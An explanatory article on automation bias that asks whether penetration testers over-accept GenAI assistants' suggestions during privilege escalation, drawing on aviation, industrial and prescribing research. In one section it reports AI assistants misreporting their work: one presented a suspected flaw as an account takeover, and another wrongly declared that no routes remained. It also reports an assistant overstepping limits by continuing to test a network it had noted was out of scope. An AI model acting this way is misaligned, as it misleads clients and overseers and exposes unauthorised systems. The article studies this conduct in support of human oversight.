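# Automation bias in penetration testing: do testers over-accept GenAI suggestions during privilege escalation?

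## What are automation bias, penetration testing and privilege escalation?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Research on it began with pilots and industrial plant operators, and later spread to medicine and the military. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Privilege escalation is the stage of the test when a tester who already has limited access tries to gain higher rights. Many testers now do this work with GenAI assistants, which suggest steps or carry them out under a person's supervision. These assistants are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

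Suppose a tester has logged in to a client's server with an ordinary employee's account and wants administrator rights. A GenAI assistant proposes a way to get them. The proposal fits what the tester has seen of the server, and the explanation reads well, but the method will not work on this machine. The tester can accept the proposal, check it first, or reject it. The question is whether testers in that position accept such proposals too often.

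### Two errors, and two ways of misjudging an aid

Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists who studied automated aids for NASA. In *Automation*, a final report to the agency, Skitka distinguished two errors. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not report it or indicated that there was nothing to find. For example, someone might post a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing and they assumed there were no mistakes.

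In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a mistake made with an automated aid shows bias only if the person could have consulted contrary evidence. For example, it would be odd to call a driver biased for following a satnav's wrong directions if there was no no-entry sign. They also exclude people whose unreasonable workload leaves them no time to check. The requirement for contrary evidence matters in penetration testing because the evidence against a suggestion is sometimes already on the screen and sometimes does not exist until somebody tries the step.

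Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person never consults the contrary evidence, though it is within easy reach, like the driver who did not look at the sign. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the aid anyway, like the driver who read the sign and decided that the satnav must be right. The distinction corresponds to two explanations in the older literature, that people use the aid as a shortcut to save mental effort and that they trust it more than its reliability warrants. A given tester could fit both explanations, but they suggest different remedies, since a reminder to look does little for someone who has already looked.

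Automation complacency, a close relative of automation bias, means checking an automated aid less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions vary but mostly share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. They object to inferring complacency only where an error has occurred, because this defines complacency partly by its presumed consequence. They see its core as a shift of attention from the automated task to other work. That shift can be sensible when the aid is highly reliable. A tester who glances at the assistant's activity once an hour while drafting the client's report may be complacent or merely efficient, depending on how often the assistant goes wrong and how serious its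 errors are.

Complacency concerns how often a person checks the aid, and automation bias concerns what the person does with its output, but the two overlap. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey set out to join two previously separate lines of research. Jovchevski and colleagues think weak automation bias resembles complacency.

People also sometimes rely on automation too little. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, start from the observation that operators both overuse automated aids, known as misuse, and underuse them, known as disuse. Part of disuse is now called algorithm aversion, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe as people discounting or overriding an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even where it demonstrably outperforms them. A tester who ignores good suggestions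 after losing an afternoon to a bad one will miss weaknesses that a real intruder might find.

Anyone who uses an imperfect aid without checking everything will accept some of its errors, so a tester who sometimes accepts a wrong suggestion is not necessarily over-relying on the assistant. Over-acceptance means accepting wrong suggestions more often than testers make comparable errors unaided, or more often than a reasonable checking policy would allow.

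### Permission, scope and higher rights

*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" use. NCSC compares it to a health check that finds high blood pressure before it does harm. A penetration test is also an attack, and would ordinarily be a crime without the system owner's permission. Under the CHECK scheme, companies assured by NCSC carry out authorised tests for British government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure.

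NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the American standards agency, divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, the organisation's management approves the test in writing and the parties agree on goals and rules before anyone touches the system. In the discovery phase, testers gather information about the target and compare it with the common weaknesses they know. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document for the client.

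Testers use the attack phase to prove that suspected weaknesses are real. An automated scanner can show only that a weakness may be present, as NIST points out, while a tester who exploits the weakness confirms it. A "finding" is a security weakness that the tester reports with evidence that it is real, and the client will spend money on repairs because of it.

Scope means the systems and actions that the client has authorised for the test. Testers and clients write it down in advance, often within the rules of engagement, which a NIST bulletin (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints. According to the British housing ministry's *How to do penetration tests*, the scope can list network addresses, web addresses and code repositories, along with the kinds of attack that testers must not attempt, such as those that put a service out of action.

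The British government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* recommends that the scope cover the whole system and not just the software, because an intruder would not stop at the software. But a wider scope exposes more of the client's working systems to tests that may damage them or leave them unusable. NIST warns that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Some clients therefore forbid certain tools or allow them only at certain hours, and a test can be set to stop just before an action that would cause damage. Under such limits, a step can be out of scope even on a machine that the tester is allowed to test.

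Privilege escalation is the part of the attack phase in which a tester tries to turn limited access rights into greater ones. An ordinary employee may be able to open a few shared folders, while an administrator can read, change or delete nearly everything. Testers often gain only limited access at first. NIST also describes tests in which the client gives the tester an employee's level of access to learn how far a malicious insider could get. In both cases, the client learns how much an intruder with the same starting access could do.

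Higher rights let the tester see more of the system, so the tester returns to discovery and then attacks again. NIST notes that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. An attack path is a sequence of steps by which a tester might reach a goal such as administrator rights. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 167 people with testing experience and an experiment with 40 testers, places privilege escalation within a broader activity called post-exploitation and attack-chain extension. This activity covers any use of access, accounts or rights already gained to get further control, on the same machine or the next one. Evidence about it is therefore relevant to privilege escalation but not specific to it.

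### Four ways of dividing the work

A GenAI assistant can be a chat window where the tester pastes questions. Most survey respondents used something more active, usually a general coding agent, a program that can run commands as well as write them. Yu and colleagues asked respondents how they divided decisions and execution with the assistant, and offered four descriptions to choose from.

In local assistance, the tester analyses the target, decides on each next step and does the testing. The assistant helps with small parts of this work, such as interpreting puzzling output or drafting code.

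In subtask delegation, the tester chooses a specific task, hands over all of it, and decides what to do next when the result comes back.

In joint decision making, the tester and the assistant go back and forth over what the environment looks like, which hypotheses are worth pursuing and how to revise the plan, with no clear handover between them.

In goal-level delegation, the tester specifies the goal, scope and constraints. The assistant then chooses which directions to pursue, plans several steps and executes them one after another, while the tester supervises and intervenes as needed.

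As the degree of automation rises from local assistance to goal-level delegation, the way testers accept suggestions changes. A tester who uses the assistant locally accepts a suggestion by reading it and carrying it out. Under goal-level delegation, the assistant may already have taken the step, so the tester accepts it by not interrupting. Carrying out a wrong suggestion looks like a commission error in Skitka's definition. Failing to interrupt a wrong step looks more like complacency, and an observer may find it hard to tell whether the tester decided to let the assistant continue or made no decision at all. Most users in the survey said they mainly worked by joint decision making or goal-level delegation, so older research on people who receive one recommendation at a time describes only part of what testers now do.

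Unlike a warning light, a language model also produces arguments for its output. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an October 2026 paper about decision support for surgeons, suggests that people put less effort into finding another interpretation when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. This is a hypothesis when applied to penetration testers, who may be less susceptible because their work consists largely of distrusting what systems present to them.

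### What a tester may wrongly accept

Organisers of hacking competitions usually hide a piece of text, called a flag, and a player who retrieves it knows that the attack worked. Yu and colleagues stress that a real test has no such signal. The tester has to choose which paths to follow, judge when to abandon one, decide whether the evidence supports a finding, and stay within the scope. An assistant can make a mistake on each of these points. It can suggest a step that will not work, wrongly conclude that no route remains, falsely claim that a step succeeded, or propose a step outside the scope.

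The assistant may suggest a step that will not work because it has mistaken the software version, misread a tool's output or written code that fails. Yu and colleagues included all three among the problems their respondents could choose from. Accepting such a step is a commission error if the tester could easily have found reasons to doubt it. Often the tester only loses some time, but a failed attempt on a client's live system can also do damage.

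When an assistant wrongly reports that no route remains, the tester's mistake is to stop. NIST advises testers who cannot exploit one weakness to try another, but a tester who accepts the assistant's verdict has no reason to do so. This leads to an omission error, in which the tester misses a route because the assistant indicated that there was nothing to find. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, one tester accepted the assistant's assessment that no viable opportunities remained and ended the test. Another received a similar assessment but asked for a broader search, after which the assistant gained a new foothold and reached the internal network. The two testers were not in identical positions, so this does not prove that the first had a way forward from that particular foothold. However, all the testers faced identically configured networks, and 13 of the 20 who had an assistant reached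 the internal network.

An assistant may wrongly claim that a step succeeded, presenting a suspected weakness as a confirmed one or a partial result as full control. In one case from the same experiment, the assistant described a suspected flaw in a password-reset function as an account takeover, although the evidence showed neither a successful reset nor a logged-in session. Another tester with the same flaw told the assistant to state that full exploitation was incomplete, and the submitted report included that statement. A tester who accepts such a false claim makes a commission error that mainly harms the client, who may repair the wrong thing or rank it too high. During privilege escalation, the error can also distort the rest of the test, because the tester then bases later steps on rights they do not have.

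*A proposal that leaves the scope* may work technically, but the client has not authorised it. The evidence against it is in the scope document, not in anything the target system displays. Yu and colleagues define the problem to include actions against systems outside the test, expansion of privileges beyond what the scope allows, and potentially destructive operations. In their experiment, one assistant listed an unauthorised network among several possible directions, and the tester picked it. The assistant then kept testing that network because the tester had chosen it, even after its own output had noted that the network was not in the original scope.

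## What did experiments in aviation and process control find?

Starting in the early 1990s, researchers tested students and airline pilots in simulated flights with automated aids that occasionally failed. Some aids monitored the instruments and reported problems. In one experiment, a computer proposed a new route around a storm. That experiment is the closest parallel to a GenAI assistant proposing an attack path, but the simpler experiments measured the errors more cleanly.

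### Missed events and wrong instructions

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency towards automation harms performance. Their participants did some flight tasks by hand while an automated system handled another, and they had to notice when the automation failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths in the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The participants could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they had other things to do and the system's constant reliability gave them little reason to look.

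In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people would have missed the same events without an aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

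Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that it missed, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without an aid. The aid itself therefore caused omission errors. Commission errors were even more frequent, as students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

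Overconfidence in the aid does not easily explain these results. The aid was right 94% of the time on each of Skitka's two measures, but the students estimated its accuracy at about 82%. They also remembered that the gauges had been accurate. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

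Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about a fifth of events, assuming that people kept trusting it as before. Likewise, an assistant could improve a tester's overall results even if the tester accepts many of its mistakes.

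The students took part for course credit and had little to lose, but professionals made the same errors. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* on pilots of modern airliners who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots made both kinds of error, and an experimental attempt to make them feel more accountable had no significant effect. When they explained their decisions, they also tended to remember confirming signs that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A tester could likewise sincerely misremember having confirmed a suggestion, so a record of what the tester looked at is better evidence than an interview.

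### A computer that proposes a route

Judging a plan is much harder than pressing a button on instruction. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied 30 airline pilots who had to reroute a flight already in the air because of bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each pilot solved the same four problems with one of three versions of a planning program, and ten pilots used each version.

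In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third version had all these tools and also displayed a suggested route before the pilot had looked at anything. Pilots could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or plan another.

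The researchers chose the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was poor. It sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, and close to where another intense storm was forecast. The program chose this route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. A western route was safer. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who saw its suggestion automatically.

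Published descriptions make this result sound larger than it was. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in their report to NASA, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which is accurate but means four pilots against one. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes the figure as a majority, but it was four in ten. With groups this small, a difference of four to one could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.3). The experiment is more valuable for its record of how the pilots reasoned, since they thought aloud as they worked.

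The first problem shows the pilots' reasoning most clearly, although every route they chose was acceptable. The computer suggested passing north of a storm, fairly close to it. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes took that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the sketchers stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant, and Layton and colleagues attributed it to one step in sketching. To draw the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on a particular navigation point, and from there could see how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm. This led the sketchers to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, saw that it cleared the weather, and accepted it. They had the same data and presumably the same knowledge of storms, but nothing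 in the task prompted them to apply that knowledge to the route.

Laziness alone does not explain why pilots accepted the bad suggestion on the San Antonio problem. Nine of the ten pilots who saw it automatically worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots in the middle group. Several of the nine planned a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then chose the eastern route without examining its dangers as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. The suggestion had become the default, and pilots replaced it only if an alternative had no visible faults. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow a label.

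Pilots who planned unaided also made mistakes. In another problem, four of the ten sketchers went south into a headwind, and three of those had never opened the wind display. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern route that nearly everyone else chose. One sketcher on the San Antonio problem took a detour that burned 24% more fuel than the western route. The only sketcher who chose the poor eastern route did so by picking one leg at a time and never comparing whole routes. Counting only the four pilots misled by the computer would leave out these errors.

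An attack path, like a flight route, has many steps, must be compared with alternatives, and can rest on an uncertain assumption that looks like a fact. An assistant that guesses a software version and builds a path on it treats the guess much as the flight planner treated the forecast. A tester who reads the finished path may judge whether the steps fit together without asking where the version number came from. Testers do have an advantage over the pilots, because they can often try the first step to see whether it works, whereas the pilots had to decide from the map.

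The timing of a suggestion also seems to matter. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) studied 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation can affect how that person assesses the situation and which solution they prefer. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on a planning aid for military analysts, reported that the harm seemed smaller when people had explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer.

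### Supervising an industrial process

Operators of chemical works and power stations supervised automation long before airline pilots used planning software. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they make errors too, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018), often assigned with little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

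One of those tasks is to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people find it very hard to keep watching something when little happens. She called the task impossible when a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can't check each decision as it comes and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

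Taking over from automation is no easier than monitoring it. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of the argument for practitioners, notes that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it. By then something is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to the argument and contends that designers too often treat human variability as a liability when few of their own solutions would work without it. The sketching pilots who gave the storm more room than the computer did would be an example of useful variability.

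Bainbridge's paper was an argument and reported no experiment. Manzey's group in Berlin later tested part of it with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Participants had to keep cabin conditions within safe limits while doing other tasks. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening other readings. The researchers recorded which readings each person opened and compared them with those a complete check required. This measures complacency more directly than counting errors does.

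Many participants checked less than they needed to, but only some followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group's first experiment, those who followed it had generally checked less than those who caught it. This fits the idea that complacency leads to commission errors, although incomplete checking often didn't lead to one. In the later experiments, some participants followed the wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to refute it. Either they saw the contradiction and discounted it, which is strong automation bias in the sense of Jovchevski and colleagues, or they looked at the numbers without taking them in. The second possibility doesn't fit neatly into the weak or strong form, since the person consulted the evidence without learning what it was.

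In penetration testing, therefore, a log that shows a tester opened the right file or ran the right query does not prove that the tester used the result, because someone who expects confirmation can look at contrary evidence and continue as before.

### How attention moves away from checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When a person has several tasks and an automated aid handles one of them, checking the aid competes with the other tasks for limited attention. A person who believes the aid is reliable tends to give more attention to the manual tasks, where neglect would be obvious immediately. Personality, attitudes to technology, workload and the aid's behaviour also influence this choice.

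The person then looks at the underlying information less often or less carefully. Usually the aid is right and nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey consider this important because each unchecked success makes checking seem unnecessary. The person gradually checks less, without ever deciding to stop. Parasuraman and Manzey compare the process to "learned carelessness", an idea from research on why people come to neglect precautions.

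Eventually the aid fails, and a person who misses the failure makes an omission or commission error. Both kinds of error come from the habit of checking the aid too little. If the error has an obvious consequence, the person trusts the aid less and checks it more, at least for a while. But an error that nobody discovers looks like another success, which strengthens the habit.

The 1993 experiment supports this account well, since the errors appeared when other tasks competed with monitoring and largely disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Skitka's experiment supports it less clearly. If the aid freed attention from the gauges, the students using it should have had more attention for the joystick task, but they tracked the target no better than students without the aid and found the whole exercise just as difficult. They may have relaxed, or the joystick task may have been too insensitive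 to show a benefit.

Inattention explains the errors of Layton's pilots even less well. On the San Antonio problem, those who saw the automatic suggestion looked at about as many kinds of weather data as those who sketched their own routes, and they explored more alternatives. They went wrong when they compared the options. Inattention still played a part, because few of them focused on how uncertain the weather was along the suggested route. But merely making them spend longer on the task would probably have failed, because they had already put effort into the alternatives.

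The part of the account most relevant to privilege escalation is how people discover errors. When a suggested step fails outright, the tester learns at once that the assistant was wrong, which should lead them to resume some checking. When the assistant wrongly dismisses a route, the tester may never find out. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, testers would become more cautious about the steps the assistant suggests but more careless about the routes it dismisses.

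### What makes the errors more likely

A more reliable aid makes fewer mistakes for people to accept, but it also gives them less practice in catching mistakes and less reason to look for them. Whether that reliability is constant also matters, as the 1993 experiment showed, because visible rises and falls in performance keep reminding people that the aid can fail. A GenAI assistant might resemble either a constant or a variable aid. Its quality may vary a great deal between tasks, but its explanations can sound equally assured throughout, so testers may find the variation hard to see.

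Workload matters mainly because tasks compete for attention. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored well when that was their only task but badly when they had two or three. An aid can draw attention away even when people are not tired or overstretched. Skitka's students with the aid did not report a heavier workload than those without it. Testers who supervise an assistant while writing the client's report, or who run several assistants at once, would be in the riskier condition of the 1993 experiment, in which people had several tasks.

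*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 experiments on the degree of automation. It ranked systems by which stages of the work they reached and how much they did at each. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved performance when it worked, and it tended to reduce workload. People with more automation performed worse when it failed, and they also had poorer situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening.

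The harm from automation seemed to rise most sharply when aids went from analysing information to choosing what to do. By this reasoning, an assistant that explains a tool's output is safer than one that picks the next step in an attack path. The joint decision making and goal-level delegation that most testers reported in the survey by Yu and colleagues would likewise carry more risk than local assistance. The San Antonio problem shows the same increase, from one pilot to three to four, though those numbers could not establish it alone.

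Onnasch and colleagues, however, mostly measured how well people coped when automation failed, which includes taking over by hand as well as spotting wrong advice. When Manzey's group compared life-support aids with different degrees of automation, the most automated aid made it harder to return to manual control, but people tended to check too little and follow wrong advice with all of them. Leaving the final decision to testers may therefore preserve their ability to take over without making them much better at rejecting bad suggestions.

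The other qualification is that laboratory findings may not apply to more complex settings. In a debate over how useful this research is to designers, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They see complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the interaction of many parts, and would rather draw principles from studying complex settings directly. Their objection matters for penetration testing, where the tester faces a system that nobody designed as an experiment and the assistant's next output depends partly on what the tester types. It weakens any forecast of how often testers will accept bad suggestions, but it gives no reason to think they will be immune to automation bias.

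Experience protects against automation bias less than one might expect. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not remove them. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. This evidence is limited because the study had only 30 pilots, all of them experienced, so it could not show how beginners would have performed. The error rates of Skitka's students also cannot be compared with those of the professional pilots, because the two groups had different tasks and aids.

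The route-planning study suggests that experts can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. Airline pilots know that storms do not follow forecasts exactly. The sketchers applied that knowledge when the task presented them with a risky leg, and most of the others did not. Similarly, a senior tester may know many reasons why a suggested step could fail, yet consider none of them when the assistant presents a complete and sensible path.

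Operators can also lose expertise. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has long monitored an automated process "may now be an inexperienced one". She was chiefly describing physical control, such as adjusting a valve by the right amount at the right time, and her observation may or may not apply to the knowledge a tester uses to judge an attack path. If it does, the testers who have delegated the most will gradually become less able to tell when the assistant is wrong.

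## How can over-acceptance be told apart from sensible trust?

If a GenAI assistant makes ten wrong suggestions during a test and the tester accepts six of them, that does not show automation bias, because the tester might have tried the same dead ends and overlooked the same routes without the assistant. And if the assistant also made a hundred good suggestions, checking every suggestion might have taken more time than the six mistakes wasted.

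### Why a count of accepted errors misleads

Researchers often start by counting how often people accept incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, anyone who follows a mostly correct aid over-relies on it each time it is wrong, even if following it was sensible.

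In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two candidate answers to a question. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. But those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Many who adopted a wrong suggestion would evidently have failed anyway, so the 61% greatly overstates the harm done by the wrong advice. A tester who rejects a bad step may likewise choose another bad one.

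One way to tell them apart is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone's first answer was correct and they changed it to match wrong advice. This leaves out errors that people would have made anyway, but it also leaves out anyone who had no first answer, and testers often turn to an assistant because they are stuck.

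Another way to tell them apart is to judge the tester's policy for relying on the AI by what they could have known at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "strategy-graded" reliance and recommends it over "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. On this view, a tester who follows an assistant that is nearly always right about a certain kind of task has not erred just because it was wrong this time.

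In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how often people choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They call this over-reliance if the rate exceeds that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They also distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often and the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

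Guo and colleagues used this separation to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. A tester could similarly accept about the right number of suggestions but choose poorly which ones to accept, in which case advice to trust the assistant less would help little.

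### The right amount of checking

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without working out how often the operator should have checked. A person responsible for several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their complaint that the label is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

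*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Learned carelessness should have made them less efficient, so their poor monitoring needs another explanation.

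The usual reply to Moray and Inagaki is that a comparison with unaided people can show harm without defining an ideal rate of checking. For example, Skitka's unaided students caught nearly all the events that the aid missed, so the aid caused most of the aided students' failures to notice them.

This reply answers the question of cause but not the question of blame. Skitka's students with the aid did better overall, so someone who knew the odds might have accepted the extra misses in exchange for the other benefits. A client can learn whether assistants make penetration tests worse by comparing aided testers with unaided ones, but a manager deciding whether a particular tester was careless also needs a standard for how much checking was reasonable.

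### Right and wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues' experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) shows how much the baseline matters. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients, using simulated hospital software. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, only one of which was unsafe for that patient. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time.

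Each student completed three scenarios with each of three kinds of software support. With correct support, the software raised an alert about the unsafe item. With incorrect support, it missed the unsafe item and raised a false alert about a safe one. With no support, it raised no alerts, and the researchers told the students to use the drug reference to check for errors. Lyell and colleagues randomised which patients were paired with each kind of support.

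| Share of scenarios in which students | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe item (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The baseline for omission errors is how often students without support miss the same unsafe item. They missed it in nearly half of those scenarios, so the missing alert accounts for only the further 28.7 percentage points. Commission errors are harder to compare because a student without support sees no false alerts. Lyell and colleagues therefore counted how often students left out a comparable safe medicine without any prompting. This happened in 7.4% of scenarios, so false alerts added 56.9 percentage points.

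Incorrect software support added about twice as many commission errors as omission errors. The raw counts are misleading because students with incorrect support still made more omission errors overall. Part of the difference in added errors arises because students missed so many unsafe items without support that their omission rate had less room to rise.

Like Skitka's aid, the software could still be worth having. If both kinds of error count equally, then on these figures it would reduce the total number of errors as long as it was right in more than about two-thirds of scenarios and students responded to it as they did here.

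Two features of the design complicate the result. Every scenario with incorrect support contained both a missing alert and a false one, so some students may have overlooked the unsafe item because they thought the false alert had already identified the problem, not because they took the missing alert to mean the item was safe. Lyell and colleagues also told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate", although they were wrong in half of the scenarios that had any. A student who believed this had some reason to trust the software. But they also told the students to double-check every alert and to believe the drug reference if the two disagreed. Looking up a medicine takes little time, and most of the unsafe items could have caused serious harm, so it is hard to defend the students who did not look.

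The students were novices treating fictional patients, and Lyell and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates for working clinicians. The percentages are an even weaker guide to penetration testers, but the three-way comparison would work just as well with testers.

### When a check is worth making

A simple rule can supply the missing standard. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

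where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss if the error passes, and c is the verification cost. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. A tester who skips a check when that figure is lower than c is using the assistant sensibly, even if the suggestion turns out to be wrong.

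In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives a similar threshold for people who check AI drafts and can search for as long as they like. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, and takes 590 minutes longer to deal with later than to repair now, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain one (5/590). Even a perfectly informed worker will let some errors through. Lijo's model also implies that, above the threshold, such a worker lets through about the same share of errors however good the AI is, because they check less when the AI is better. If that holds for testers, a constant number of accepted errors would not show that they had become careless.

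The rule gives very different answers for different suggestions. The numbers in the next two cases are invented.

Suppose the assistant suggests a step that has a 30% chance of being wrong and, if wrong, will fail visibly within five minutes. The tester could first spend ten minutes checking it, which would catch a fault 80% of the time. The check would save only 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.2 minutes on average, so the tester should try the step without it. Even if the assistant were always wrong, the check would save only four minutes. But if one wrong attempt in a hundred also took down a client's service, doing harm equivalent to 100 hours of work, the average loss from a wrong attempt would rise from five minutes to 65. The check would then save 15.6 minutes on average and be worth making.

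In the other case, the assistant reports that no route to administrator rights remains, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. An independent search would take an hour and find a remaining route half of the time. If missing a route harms the client as much as losing 40 hours of work, the search saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 2,400 = 120 minutes and takes 60. The tester should search, even though the assistant is only a third as likely to be wrong as in the first case. Judging testers by how many errors they accept would give the wrong answer, because a tester who followed the rule would accept many bad steps and question a verdict that was usually right.

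The answer in the second case depends on whose loss counts. A missed route harms the client, who may never learn of it, while searching for it takes the tester's time. A tester who considered only their own time would be rational to stop. Apparent automation bias may then be a problem of incentives, which a warning about AI errors would not fix.

The rule also requires a value for p, which testers rarely know. In the second case, the search is not worthwhile if the assistant's verdict is wrong less than 5% of the time. By the formula Lijo uses, a tester would need to investigate 59 such verdicts thoroughly and find them all correct to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was that low. Few testers will have done this for their current assistant, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

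Testers should not use the rule to decide what is in scope. If a client refuses to authorise an action, the tester may not take it, even to save a few minutes.

### An experiment that would answer the question

To test whether testers over-accept suggestions during privilege escalation, researchers could build a practice network in which they know every route to higher privileges. Experienced testers would work through it with an assistant whose output the researchers control at certain points. At each of these points, the tester would randomly receive a correct suggestion, a planted wrong one, or none. The researchers would plant only one error at a time, to avoid the ambiguity in the prescribing experiment, and would choose a baseline to match that error.

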